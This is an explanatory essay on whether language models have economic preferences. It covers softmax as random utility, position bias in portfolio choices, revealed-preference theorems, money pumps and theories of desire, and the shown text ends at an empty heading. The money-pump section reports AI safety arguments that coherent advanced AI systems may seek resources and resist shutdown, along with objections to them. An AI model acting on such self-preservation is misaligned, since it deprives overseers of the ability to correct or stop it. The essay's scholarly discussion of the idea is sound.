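# Do language models have preferences, and are their economic choices decisions?

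## What is a preference, and what happens when a language model picks an option?

A language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue the text it receives. People now use these models to make financial decisions. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) mention negotiating for clients, preparing lending decisions and advising households on saving. In each case, someone delegates a choice without specifying every trade-off, and the model's output determines the rest. Economists have begun to test models much as they test people. They offer two lotteries, two portfolios or two tasks, record the answer, repeat this many times, and look for a set of scores on the options that would reproduce the answers. Whether these scores describe preferences is disputed, partly because the word "preference" means different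 things in economics, philosophy and psychology.

### Preference, utility and risk

Suppose a commuter can get to work by train, car or bus. The train always takes 45 minutes. The car takes 25 minutes on half the days and 55 on the other half, an average of 40. The bus takes an hour. On Monday she takes the train. That act is her choice, and other people can observe it. Her preference is the ranking of train above car that should explain the choice and predict what she does on Tuesday. But she may take the train even though she prefers the car, for example because the car is being repaired.

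The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to somebody, and comparative because it ranks one thing against another. "Evaluation" is contentious because it suggests a mind that values things. Some economists treat preferences only as patterns in choices, while their opponents insist that a preference is a state of mind that machines lack. Theories of desire divide along similar lines. For measurement, we can start with a minimal definition, in which a preference is a ranking of one option above another that should explain or predict what the chooser does.

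A ranking is complete if, for any two options, it places one above the other or ranks them equally. It is transitive if, whenever it places train above car and car above bus, it also places train above bus.

A utility function assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers. For the commuter, the numbers could be 3 for the train, 2 for the car and 1 for the bus, or 90, 12 and 7, because only the order matters. If she had ranked train above car, car above bus and bus above train, no three numbers could represent her ranking. The modern function starts from the ranking and only records it, whereas many nineteenth-century economists took utility to be an amount of pleasure. Economists use gambles to give the gaps between the numbers a meaning as well. If the commuter is indifferent between going by car and a gamble that gives her the train with an 80% chance and the bus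 otherwise, the car has a utility of 0.8 on a scale where the bus has 0 and the train has 1.

She gives up five minutes on average by taking the train, in return for knowing when she will arrive. Economists call this risk aversion. A risk-neutral commuter would drive because the car is faster on average, and a risk-seeking one might drive even if it were slower on average. A chooser's risk attitude is how much expected gain it will give up to avoid uncertainty or to take it on.

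### From the prompt to the letter

Buchanan and Foster illustrate their method with a choice between two annual portfolios. Portfolio A has an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and Portfolio B has an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The standard deviation measures how far a year's return typically lies from the average. If returns follow a bell curve, A returns between −5% and 15% in about two years out of three, and B between −8% and 32%. The prompt asks for the preferred portfolio, allows only "A" or "B" as a reply, and ends with the words "I choose Option". B has a higher expected return but also more risk, so calculation alone can't make either answer correct, and the choice depends on how the chooser weighs return against risk. Picking B shows only that seven more points of expected return outweighed ten more points of standard deviation.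 A fairly cautious investor might make the same choice, so it doesn't show a taste for risk.

What happens when a model receives this prompt is mechanical. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The network processes the whole sequence and gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next place in the text. "A" and "B" get logits, and so do "the", "Paris" and the comma. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

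$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting the model's operator can often change. The next token is drawn at random according to these probabilities.

At a given temperature, the relative probability of two labels depends only on the difference between their logits. If the logit of "B" is 1 higher than that of "A", and we ignore all other tokens, the model picks "B" 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the share of "B" answers approaches 100%. At very high temperatures, all tokens become about equally likely, so the answer is nearly random. At temperature 1, the model would still answer "A" in about a quarter of runs, so a single "A" is weak evidence about which label has the higher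 logit. Where a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts), researchers can read the logits directly. With closed models such as GPT-4o or Claude, they mostly have to repeat the question and count the answers. In their main estimation, Buchanan and Foster presented each menu to the closed models 20 times.

Some of the probability also falls on tokens other than the permitted labels. In Buchanan and Foster's tests, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of it there. One possible source is formatting, since some models tend to put an asterisk or similar mark before an answer. Buchanan and Foster use "completeness" for the share that falls on the permitted labels. This differs from completeness of a ranking, because a model can answer "A" or "B" every time without ranking anything.

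The logits depend on the network's training, which has two main stages. According to *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) on the blog of the AI company Anthropic, developers first train the network to predict how existing documents continue. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. The base model can continue a story, a speech or a forum thread, and to do so well it has to represent what the people in the text believe and want. To get an assistant from it, developers format the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and let the network write the assistant's turns. In the second stage, post-training, they adjust the weights to make these turns more helpful and accurate. The character speaking in these turns, the Assistant, is a persona. Marks and colleagues compare the network to an author and the Assistant to a character in the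 author's story, though they are unsure how complete this picture is. If it is right, the logit of "B" reflects the network's estimate of what the Assistant would answer.

Developers can also use post-training to shape the persona itself. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* calls this character training and describes it as crafting traits, values and manner into the weights, where they underlie every conversation. A system prompt, by contrast, is a set of standing instructions that a service's operator places before the user's text, for example that the assistant advises pensioners and should be careful with their savings. Such an instruction can shift the logits of "A" and "B" considerably without changing any weights, but only while it remains in the text.

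Buchanan and Foster force the model to answer in a single token, so one pass through the network determines the answer. Many current models write out their reasoning first. Each token of reasoning joins the text from which the network computes the next logits, so the prompt may have grown by several hundred words of the model's own output before it answers. Those words would differ in another run. The probability of "B" is therefore an average over all the reasoning the model might have produced, weighted by how likely each piece was, and no single set of logits contains it. For this reason, Buchanan and Foster claim to measure only the default that a model brings to a choice before it reasons.

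### Four things that might be the model's preference

A claim that a model prefers portfolio B, or that it prefers safe investments, could be about at least four things.

A claim about a model's preference could refer to the model's statements about itself. For example, a model may reply to a question about financial risk that it favours caution. This is a stated preference, and it mentions no particular portfolio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when a person makes such a statement, we can treat it as more behaviour or as a report from someone with privileged access to her own mind. A model's statement is generated token by token through softmax, just as the letter "B" is, and post-training may have shaped its wording directly. We would need a separate reason to think the statement tracks whatever produces the model's picks before we could read it as a report.

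The claim could also rest on the letter that follows "I choose Option". This hypothetical choice is far more specific than the general statement, but no money changes hands and the model has nothing further to do. Buchanan and Foster call it a revealed preference, the economists' term for a preference inferred from choices.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, use the term more strictly. They count only choices with consequences, meaning choices that determine what the model then has to do. In one of their experiments, a model chooses between a shorter and a longer batch of the same chore, such as converting five or ten temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius. It names its choice on the first line of its response and then has to do the work. (For one set of long professional tasks, they cut the output off after 300 tokens to save money, but the model had no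 way of knowing this when it chose.) They don't apply the term to an earlier experiment that told models they controlled a runaway trolley, because a model was unlikely to infer that the trolley was real. The portfolio question would become a choice with consequences if the model had access to a brokerage account and had to place the order for the portfolio it named.

The stricter usage is based on experiments with people, who have a motive to answer truthfully when their answer determines what they get. In Wang and colleagues' design, the stake is the task itself, so the model has to do what it picks. This does not show that the stake motivates a model as payment motivates a person. Payment works because people want the money, and whether a model wants anything is the question at issue. The design does ensure that the model makes its pick during real work, which is useful under any theory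 of preference.

Finally, the claim could be about the model's decision policy, the whole mapping from situations to probabilities of actions that its weights and settings produce. The policy covers the model's responses to the portfolio prompt, to the same portfolios laid out as a table, and to the same prompt in Spanish, at another temperature, under the pensioners' system prompt, or after a long conversation about a stock market crash. Experiments test only a small part of it. Buchanan and Foster's grid of 170 portfolios alone allows 14,365 pairs, and they sample from these and repeat the tests on the models with published weights in two further wordings. The general statement, the hypothetical pick and the pick with consequences are all outputs of the same policy, but they need not be consistent. A model could describe itself as cautious, answer "B" in the test and buy A through the brokerage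 account. Every model has a policy, even one that answers at random, so having a policy does not show that a model ranks its options.

### Swapping the labels

A model's pick may not express any ranking of the portfolios. One can check this by swapping the labels, so that A is now the one with 12% and B the one with 5%. A model that chose "B" for its content must now answer "A". If it answers "B" both times, the letter or its place in the list determined the answer. Researchers call this tendency position bias.

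The check also makes it possible to correct for a bias towards one label. Suppose the logit of "A" minus that of "B" is −1 in the original prompt and +3 in the swapped one. Half the difference between the two figures is −2, which means the content favours the 12% portfolio by 2. Half their sum is +1, which is the bias towards "A" regardless of which portfolio it labels. The content effect is larger than the bias, so the model picks the 12% portfolio in both prompts. If the content effect were only 0.5, the model would answer "A" both times, picking the safe portfolio in one prompt and the risky one in the other.

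Buchanan and Foster found this pattern in seven models with published weights. Position decided none of the 1,260 pairs of prompts in which one portfolio had both the higher return and the lower risk. It decided 14% of the pairs in which more return came with more risk, as in the running example, and 42% of those in which the fitted utilities of the two portfolios were about equal. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports a conjecture by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka that order matters most when a model is unsure between its top few options, and these results agree with it. The bias is therefore strongest in the choices that would be most informative about a chooser's risk attitude.

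Buchanan and Foster let four of the models reason before answering, but this did not remove the effect of option order. In three, the push towards the first option grew, from 0.17 to 2.63 logits in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen 3 8B, it became a push towards the second option. However, *Bits or permutations?* cites a comparison in which models' written answers changed less when the options were reordered than their first-token probabilities did, in cases where the two disagreed.

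Swapping two portfolios changes both their letters and their positions, so it doesn't show whether a model favours the letter "A" or whichever option comes first, as *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) points out for exam questions. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, researchers agree that the effect is large but disagree about its direction and cause. Buchanan and Foster tried randomly selected tokens as labels and saw no meaningful difference, which suggests that the letter "A" is not special in their prompts. The cause matters less for measurement, because experimenters can show every pair in both orders, or randomise the order and estimate the bias, as Wang and colleagues do. But the corrected figure is an average over the two orders, so a client who sends the question once, in one order, still gets a pick affected by the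 bias.

The model's answer of "B" raises two questions. The first is whether its statement about risk, its hypothetical pick, its pick with consequences or its policy as a whole is a preference, either in the thin sense of a ranking that predicts the model's choices or in some stronger sense. The second is who, if anyone, has decided to put a client's money into portfolio B if it goes there because of that answer.

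## What does a utility function fitted to choices show about the chooser?

Suppose a researcher fits a utility function to a thousand of a language model's choices between portfolios and finds that the model nearly always picked the portfolio with the higher utility. Her justification for describing the model as maximising this function comes from representation theorems, which show that a chooser whose preferences or choices obey certain rules can be described as maximising a numerical quantity.

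### The representation theorems

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known of these theorems in 1944. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with their probabilities. Thornley states it with four axioms in *There are no coherence theorems*. The ranking must be complete and transitive, like the commuter's ranking of train, car and bus. It must also satisfy independence. Since the commuter prefers the train to the car, independence requires her to prefer "train if heads, bus if tails" to "car if heads, bus if tails", because tails puts her on the bus in both. The fourth axiom, continuity, rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no probability can offset them. She must rank some gamble between train and bus above the car, and some other gamble between them below it.

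Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that, for all lotteries $X$ and $Y$,

$$X \succ Y \iff \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) > \sum_i q_i\,u(x_i)$$

Here $X \succ Y$ means that the chooser strictly prefers $X$ to $Y$, and $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities of outcome $x_i$ under $X$ and $Y$. Each sum is an expected utility.

The function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, so one can multiply all the utilities by the same positive number and add the same constant to each. The commuter's utilities of 1 for the train, 0.8 for the car and 0 for the bus could just as well be 70, 60 and 20. On both scales the car lies four-fifths of the way from bus to train, and only such comparisons of gaps are meaningful. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) notes that most economists would not consider it meaningful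 to call one utility twice as large as another, and that many reject using such utilities to compare people's satisfaction. Likewise, functions fitted to the choices of two language models can show that one gives up more return to avoid risk, but not that it cares more about the outcome.

The theorem applies only to choices that meet its conditions, and people's choices often don't. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to prefer the 11% chance too, and no function $u$ fits the people who don't.

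Von Neumann and Morgenstern start from preferences, but another line of work starts from purchases. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces it to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson, who wanted to rid economics of utility, which most economists thought nobody could measure. He looked for rules that economists could check from choices alone. Suppose beans cost $1 a tin and soup $2, and a shopper buys two tins of beans and five of soup, for $12. The next week beans cost $2 and soup $1, and she buys five tins of beans and two of soup, again for $12. In each week the other week's basket would have cost only $9. She has chosen each basket over the other when the other was cheaper, which breaks Samuelson's rule.

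Hendrik Houthakker extended the rule in 1950 from pairs of baskets to longer chains, and showed that choices obeying it have the same implications for demand as a utility function. Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to construct such a function from a finite list of purchases. One looks for a utility $U_t$ for each week's basket and a positive number $\lambda_t$, the value of an extra dollar in that week, so that for every two weeks $s$ and $t$

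$$U_s \le U_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the basket and $p_t$ the prices in week $t$. In words, the basket of week $s$ can't be worth more than that of week $t$ plus the value of the extra money it would have cost in week $t$. For the shopper with the tins, each basket would have to be worth less than the other, so there is no solution. Where there is one, economists use the function to predict what the shopper will buy at prices they have not yet observed.

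Afriat's theorem assumes that the shopper always wants more of something. Without this assumption, a utility function could be fitted to any list of purchases, because a function that gave every basket the same number would make every purchase a best choice.

### A summary of choices or their cause?

The theorems justify saying only that the commuter, or a language model whose choices obey the rules, chooses as if maximising expected utility. Neither has to calculate expected utility, and economists and philosophers disagree about what else follows. For behaviourists, saying that the commuter prefers the train to the car means only that she chooses the train, or would choose it, when she could have either. Mentalists think the preference is a state of the commuter that, together with her beliefs, causes her choices, and that the choices are evidence of it. The philosopher Daniel Hausman,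 for example, takes a preference to be an evaluation of one option as better than another, considering everything the chooser finds relevant.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a radical behaviourism in 2008 under the name "mindless economics". In Dietrich and List's summary, they accept only choices as evidence for an economic theory and regard two theories that imply the same choices as equivalent. The best case for the behavioural reading rests on weaker claims. Thoma (2021) points out in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that people choose from habit, on impulse, out of obligation or after long thought, and researchers have fruitfully applied decision theory to rats and pigeons. If the same mathematics describes all these choosers, it makes sense to set aside the mechanism and ask only whether the choices are consistent. This position is attractive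 for studying language models because an economist can estimate how much return a model gives up for safety without first settling whether it wants anything.

Thoma also argues that the preferences in economists' models are too finely specified to be ordinary desires. Her example is someone who drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To give this person a consistent ranking, a theorist has to describe the options as "coffee on a day without a meeting", "tea before a meeting" and so on. But on the first day she probably just felt like coffee, and had no attitude towards coffee on a day without a meeting.

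Mentalists object that the behavioural reading makes preferences useless for explanation. If the commuter's preference for the train is the pattern of her choosing it, then "she took the train because she prefers it" means little more than "she took the train because she takes it". Dietrich and List add an argument from scientific practice. Physicists accept that electrons exist because their best theories require them. The best theories of individual choice all contain something that functions as a preference, so economists should provisionally accept that it corresponds to something real, unless they doubt the theories themselves.

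Dietrich and List illustrate the practical difference with an example by Amartya Sen. A dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one. Offered only the medium and the small, he takes the small one. No ranking of the apples fits both choices. He may be polite, or eager to be liked, or have complicated tastes that include not wanting to take the largest apple on the plate. These explanations all entail the same choices at the table, but they would lead us to expect different answers if we asked him, and perhaps different behaviour elsewhere.

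Two papers defend the behaviourist view against these objections. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, rejects the view of explanation behind the charge of circularity and proposes instead that theories explain by unifying phenomena. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes that economists need some mental states, such as beliefs, to describe the options a person chooses between, but holds that preferences themselves can still be understood in terms of behaviour.

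The most important point in this dispute for fitted functions is Beck's about the coffee drinker. Suppose an economist observes her only on days without meetings. A utility function that always puts coffee above tea perfectly summarises what she did, but it is wrong about whatever produces her choices and will fail on the first day with a meeting. A behaviourist who counts what she would choose as part of her preference can also say that the function is wrong, but then its fit to her past choices no longer establishes her preference. On either view, a good fit to a model's last thousand answers is not enough to know what it will do with the next client's money.

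Dietrich and List report that Samir Okasha favours a mentalist reading of decision theory for explaining what people do and a behaviourist reading for prescribing what they should do.

### Fits that could not have failed

If a function would fit any behaviour, fitting it to an agent's choices gives us no information about the agent or even the choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) construct such a reward function in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. It gives 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else. A model that answers "A" to every question, whatever the portfolios, maximises this function perfectly, and so does a stone that rolls downhill.

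The softmax formula gives language models a more elaborate version of the same thing. Buchanan and Foster prove that drawing a token by softmax is exactly equivalent to the following procedure. Give each token $i$ the total

$$U_i = u_i + \tau\,\epsilon_i$$

where $u_i$ is its logit, $\tau$ is the temperature and $\epsilon_i$ is a fresh random number from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail to the right. Then output the token with the highest total. Economists have used this form since the 1970s as a random utility model of human choice. The $u_i$ are the steady part of a person's utility, and the noise stands for everything else that moved her on the day.

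When two tokens have logits 2 and 1, the model picks the second only if its noise exceeds the first's by more than 1 at temperature 1, or by more than 2 at temperature 0.5, where the noise counts for half as much. The first token's probabilities are therefore 73% and 88%, the same as the softmax formula gives. If the tokens are "A" and "B" after a question about two portfolios, we could say that the model gets a utility of 2 from the first portfolio and 1 from the second, plus noise.

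The prompt could also be "The capital of France is", with "Paris" and "a" as the two tokens. With the same logits, the percentages and the utility representation would be the same, but nobody would conclude that the model prefers Paris. The equivalence comes from softmax, so it holds for every prompt, network and set of weights, including random ones. Buchanan and Foster write that an economist normally has to infer a person's utility, whereas a language model's can be read off directly. But the number read off is a logit, and it is a further claim that this logit measures the utility of a portfolio.

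That claim becomes testable when the same portfolio appears in different prompts. Buchanan and Foster write the logit of each label as

$$u_i(x) = \kappa V_i(x) + \zeta(x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $V_i$ is the underlying utility, $\kappa$ is a scale that must stay the same in all prompts, and $\zeta$ is a shift that affects all tokens in one prompt equally and so cancels out of every comparison within it. Suppose a model favours portfolio A over B by 1 logit, and B over C by 1.5. If each portfolio has one utility, the model must favour A over C by 2.5, and at temperature 1 it must pick A over C 92% of the time. Nothing in the network's architecture guarantees this. The model could favour A over C by 0.3, or favour C. As Buchanan and Foster themselves stress, their axioms are restrictions that they impose and test.

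The number of such restrictions grows quickly with the number of options. A utility function for their 170 portfolios has only 169 utility differences that can be set freely. If it reproduces the logit gaps of all 14,365 pairs, more than 14,000 of those gaps could have differed from what the function implies. A formula that derives every portfolio's utility from its return and standard deviation, with a single parameter for risk aversion, is even more restrictive, so the data could contradict it in more ways.

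The size of a fitted gap can reflect both how much a model values the difference between two options and how noisy its choices are. With sampled answers, $\kappa$ affects the choice probabilities only through its ratio to the temperature. A model that picks A 88% of the time may therefore value the difference more than one that picks it 73% of the time, or it may just be less noisy.

A restriction also rules nothing out unless the researcher decides in advance what counts as the same option. The polite guest's choices become consistent if "the medium apple when a larger one is there" and "the medium apple when it is the largest" are different options. In Beck's account of Thoma's proposal, an option's description should include any feature that the chooser perceives and that affects the choice. If a language model registers the order of a list, this rule would make "portfolio B, listed first"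 and "portfolio B, listed second" different options, and position bias would no longer be an inconsistency. With enough relabelling of this kind, some utility function would again fit any set of choices. When an assistant invests a client's money, there is a good reason not to relabel, because the client receives the same portfolio wherever it was listed. But that reason comes from the client's purposes rather than from the model's choices.

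### Wants, beliefs and mistakes

Even choices that pass every test may not show what the chooser wants, because they also depend on what it believes. In an example that Beck takes from Thoma, Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi paste because he thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who infers from this that Sam likes wasabi will make bad predictions about what he eats next.

The same ambiguity affects estimates of risk attitude. Suppose a chooser is indifferent between $40 for certain and a lottery that the prompt describes as a 50% chance of $100. It may accept the 50% and be risk-averse, or it may be risk-neutral and treat the chance as 40% because it has learned that such offers tend to overstate the odds. Leonard Savage's theorem derives both a person's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences, but it too requires those preferences to satisfy a set of axioms. An experimenter can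 narrow the possibilities by varying the stated probabilities and amounts, but must still assume something about how the chooser uses those numbers.

The problem is harder if the chooser can make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. Someone who sees only the behaviour has to infer both at once. A model that picks the safer portfolio from every menu may want safety and choose well, want risk and get every choice backwards, or want nothing and follow a fixed rule. More data can't separate these explanations, since Armstrong and Mindermann's argument already assumes an observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation.

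Most of the paper explains why choosing the simplest explanation fails. The paper measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair of planner and reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra symbols, so "wants risk and gets everything backwards" is almost as simple as "wants safety and chooses well". The fixed rule with no wants is among the simplest pairs, because applying the planner to the reward in any pair gives the behaviour, and a very short program can build the fixed-rule pair from that behaviour.

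They argue that a sensible account of a human being has to be longer, because it must specify each bias and its strength, including why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They offer this part as a conjecture with qualitative support, and the whole result depends on a reasonable choice of programming language. Even with these caveats, the argument strongly suggests a limit on what fitted functions show. If a short formula predicts thousands of choices, there is a pattern in them, but the formula's shortness doesn't show how much of the pattern comes from what the chooser wants and how much comes from error.

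People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these assumptions normative because they can't be derived from observation. But such assumptions vary. When Slovic and Tversky asked people which choices between Allais's lotteries were rational, their answers differed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

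Economists usually assume that people choose well apart from random noise, so that the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its value. This is the softmax rule again, used here as a theory of how the chooser behaves. It works if errors are random, but systematic errors end up in the fitted utility function as preferences. The correction for position bias also depends on an assumption about what counts as an error, because it treats one part of the logit gap as bias and the other as preference. The data are equally compatible with a model that prefers whichever option is listed first.

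Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to someone who knows only behaviour. Dietrich and List argue that the evidence for a theory of choice can grow, as it did in biology with better microscopes, and researchers can examine the inner workings of a network whose weights are published. If they found that a model computes which portfolio is riskier and that this result drives its answer, they could rule out some planners. They would still need a reason to call one component a preference and another a mistake.

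### Money pumps

Consistency may matter for a more practical reason. Suppose an assistant manages a client's savings and has cyclic preferences, ranking portfolio A above B, B above C, and C above A. It will pay a $10 fee to exchange a portfolio for one it prefers. The client starts with A.

1. A broker offers C for A. The assistant prefers C and pays $10.
2. The broker offers B for C. The assistant prefers B and pays another $10.
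3. The broker offers A for B. The assistant prefers A and pays another $10.

The client has her original portfolio back and $30 less. After a hundred rounds she has lost $3,000, although the assistant followed its preferences in every trade. Buchanan and Foster give this problem, called a money pump, as a reason to test models for cycles, which were rare in their portfolio tasks.

AI safety researchers have drawn a much larger conclusion from such cases. They argue that an agent that can't be described as maximising expected utility is liable to end up with something worse than it could have had. They expect sufficiently advanced AI systems to avoid this and therefore to maximise expected utility, which may well lead them to seek resources and resist being switched off. Rohin Shah has objected that maximising some utility function doesn't imply having goals in the ordinary sense, since any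 behaviour maximises one. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with him and argues that the pressure towards coherence does push systems towards having goals.

Thornley argues that the theorems people cite for the first step don't establish it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links axioms to a utility function and doesn't concern losses or exploitation. The complete class theorem, also often cited, does concern losses, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money pumps are arguments for the axioms, and they rest on assumptions about how an agent will act when it faces a series of offers. Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives a money pump for completeness and for each of the other three axioms, but his arguments for those three assume completeness.

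Thornley argues that a chooser can have incomplete preferences even though it has to pick something. If it picks X half the time and Y half the time, it may be indifferent between them, or it may have what he calls a preferential gap, which makes its preferences incomplete. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever one gains a dollar. But someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still prefer neither when the egg comes with an extra dollar.

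Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that even when preferences are incomplete, there can be a utility function that gives X a higher number than Y whenever the chooser prefers X to Y. But X can also have the higher number when the chooser has no preference between them. Truman Bewley traced gaps in preferences to uncertainty about probabilities. Suppose a bet pays $100 if a share price rises, and an investor who cares only about expected money can say only that the chance is between 40% and 60%. She will take the bet over any sure amount below $40 and reject it for any above $60. Between those amounts she has no preference, and raising the sure amount from $50 to $51 doesn't give her one. When she has no preference, Bewley's investor keeps what she already has.

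A fitted logit model cannot represent a gap in preferences because it assigns every option a number, so options chosen equally often get equal utilities. To detect a gap, an experimenter would have to take two portfolios that the language model chooses equally often, improve one in small steps, and see whether the language model's choices change.

A money pump can also exploit gaps. The owner of the egg has no preference between it and the album, so she may trade the egg for the album. She also has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, so she may then pay $1 to trade back. She ends up with the egg and a dollar less. Unlike the assistant with the cycle, she never had to accept, since neither trade gave her something she preferred. Thornley shows that she can protect herself by never choosing anything she ranks below an option she has already turned down. After giving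 up the egg, she would refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. If her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own later choices, this policy never makes her act against a preference.

The policy requires her to remember what she turned down. A language model that receives each offer in a fresh conversation has no record of what it turned down unless someone includes one in the prompt. Its weights may contain the same gaps she has, but without that record the client could still lose the dollar.

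## Which accounts of desire let a language model have preferences?

Suppose an assistant pays a dollar to get back a portfolio it has just traded away. Whether it wanted either portfolio depends on what wanting is. Philosophers have written more about desires than about preferences, but the two are closely linked. On a common view, a commuter prefers the train to the car if she wants to take the train more than she wants to drive. If a language model has no desires, then on this view it has no preferences either, except in the weaker sense of a ranking that predicts its choices.

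In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) sorts theories of desire into two groups. Deep theories treat beliefs and desires as internal states that represent the world and that a system can use in reasoning and deciding. Shallow theories treat them as dispositions of the whole system, like conscientiousness in a person, and make no specific claims about the underlying mechanism. A language model can satisfy a shallow theory more easily than a deep one. Other accounts require feeling, biological need or a particular kind of learning.

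### Desires as good explanations

According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the relevance of this view to language models. They judge an explanation by its accuracy, how many situations it covers, and how easily people can derive predictions from it. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to be on the ground is a poor explanation, because we have no independent way to tell when an apple wants this. If we say that a woman buys coffee because she wants some, we can also predict that she will stop wanting it after several cups and may want it again tomorrow. Atomic physics would be more accurate, but nobody could use it to predict whether she will buy a coffee.

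The best-known version is Daniel Dennett's. As Frankish presents it, we can predict a system's behavior from the laws of physics, from what it was designed to do, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which Dennett calls the intentional stance. If the intentional stance gives us substantial predictive power that we can't feasibly get in the other two ways, the system really has those beliefs and desires. But we should attribute only the beliefs and desires we need to make the predictions. A thermostat may want to keep something at some level, but it doesn't want the room to be warm, because it can't tell rooms from other things.

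David Lewis's work appears on both sides of Frankish's division. Frankish lists a 1972 paper by Lewis among the deep theories, while *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1974 paper by Lewis for the idea that to have a mind is to be interpretable against a background of rationality and truth. On this view, an interpreter looks for beliefs and desires that make the system's behaviour mostly rational and its beliefs mostly true.

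Some utility function fits any behaviour, but interpretationists can reply that a model has a desire only if attributing it helps predict what the model does. If a model prints "A" whatever the portfolios are, the rule "it prints A" predicts everything it does, and a desire adds nothing. But if a model accepts risk for enough extra return across thousands of menus, in new wordings, and when it places orders, then "it wants return and dislikes risk" predicts behaviour that nobody could work out by hand from the weights. An interpretationist should then say that the model prefers some portfolios to others.

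Interpretationists accept that a chess program would have desires too, though one might object that this makes desires too easy to have. Lederman and Mahowald stress that on the interpretationist view very simple creatures can have desires, and that neither consciousness nor intelligence is required. Deciding which desires to attribute is a more difficult problem.

### Does a chatbot want anything besides chatting?

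Frankish adopts Dennett's view because he wants to give language models the benefit of the doubt. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac was married, whether he was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was that day, and where a fan called Sally should go to see the town where he married. The answers were all consistent with a wedding in Berdychiv, Ukraine. Frankish thinks one could have predicted them only by attributing to the model the belief that Balzac married there. In another trial, however, the model answered Paris.

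Frankish is much less willing to attribute desires to language models. When we take the intentional stance, we attribute to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs. People want to inform, warn and comfort each other because they are social animals who can't meet their needs alone. A language model has no body to maintain and no offspring to raise, and it gains nothing by informing anyone. Frankish therefore concludes that it has no communicative desires, which are desires to convey something to a hearer and usually to affect the hearer by doing so.

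This leaves the model's replies without a motive, so he attributes to it a desire to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives texts from an unknown source and has to answer cooperatively by the standards of human conversation, which means being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. The model's only other desires are for the particular outputs the game requires. He writes that models are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs and almost no desires.

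On this reading, a model answers "B" to the portfolio question because it wants to play and believes that "B" is a good move, not because it prefers one of the portfolios. The risk attitude that Buchanan and Foster fitted to such answers would describe the model's beliefs about which answers are appropriate. Treating it as a preference would confuse wants with beliefs, as in the wasabi example, except that here nearly everything we learn from the choices is about belief.

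Frankish's argument from needs is weaker than it looks, because he also attributes a desire to a chess program, which has no needs either. He says that the program wants to play chess, on the grounds that this is the most economical attribution that predicts its moves. Since a system without needs can have a desire, the case for attributing only the desire to play the chat game to a language model has to rest on economy. Frankish argues that we can't say the same of people, because their speech is embedded in a much larger body of non-linguistic behaviour, which we can't predict without attributing many desires to them.

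That answer separates people from models less sharply once a model can use tools. Suppose the assistant has access to a brokerage account. It orders portfolio B, checks whether the order went through, and tries another route if it didn't. "It wants the client to hold B" predicts this behavior better than "it wants to reply cooperatively". Frankish could answer that a cooperative reply now includes placing the order, but then the model's beliefs about good moves have to include a ranking of portfolios. Frankish allows that two ways of attributing beliefs and desires may differ only in notation if they predict the same responses. A shallow theorist therefore needs a case where the two predict different behavior, such as a model that keeps pursuing B after the user has made clear that A would be just as welcome.

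### New names and missing intentions

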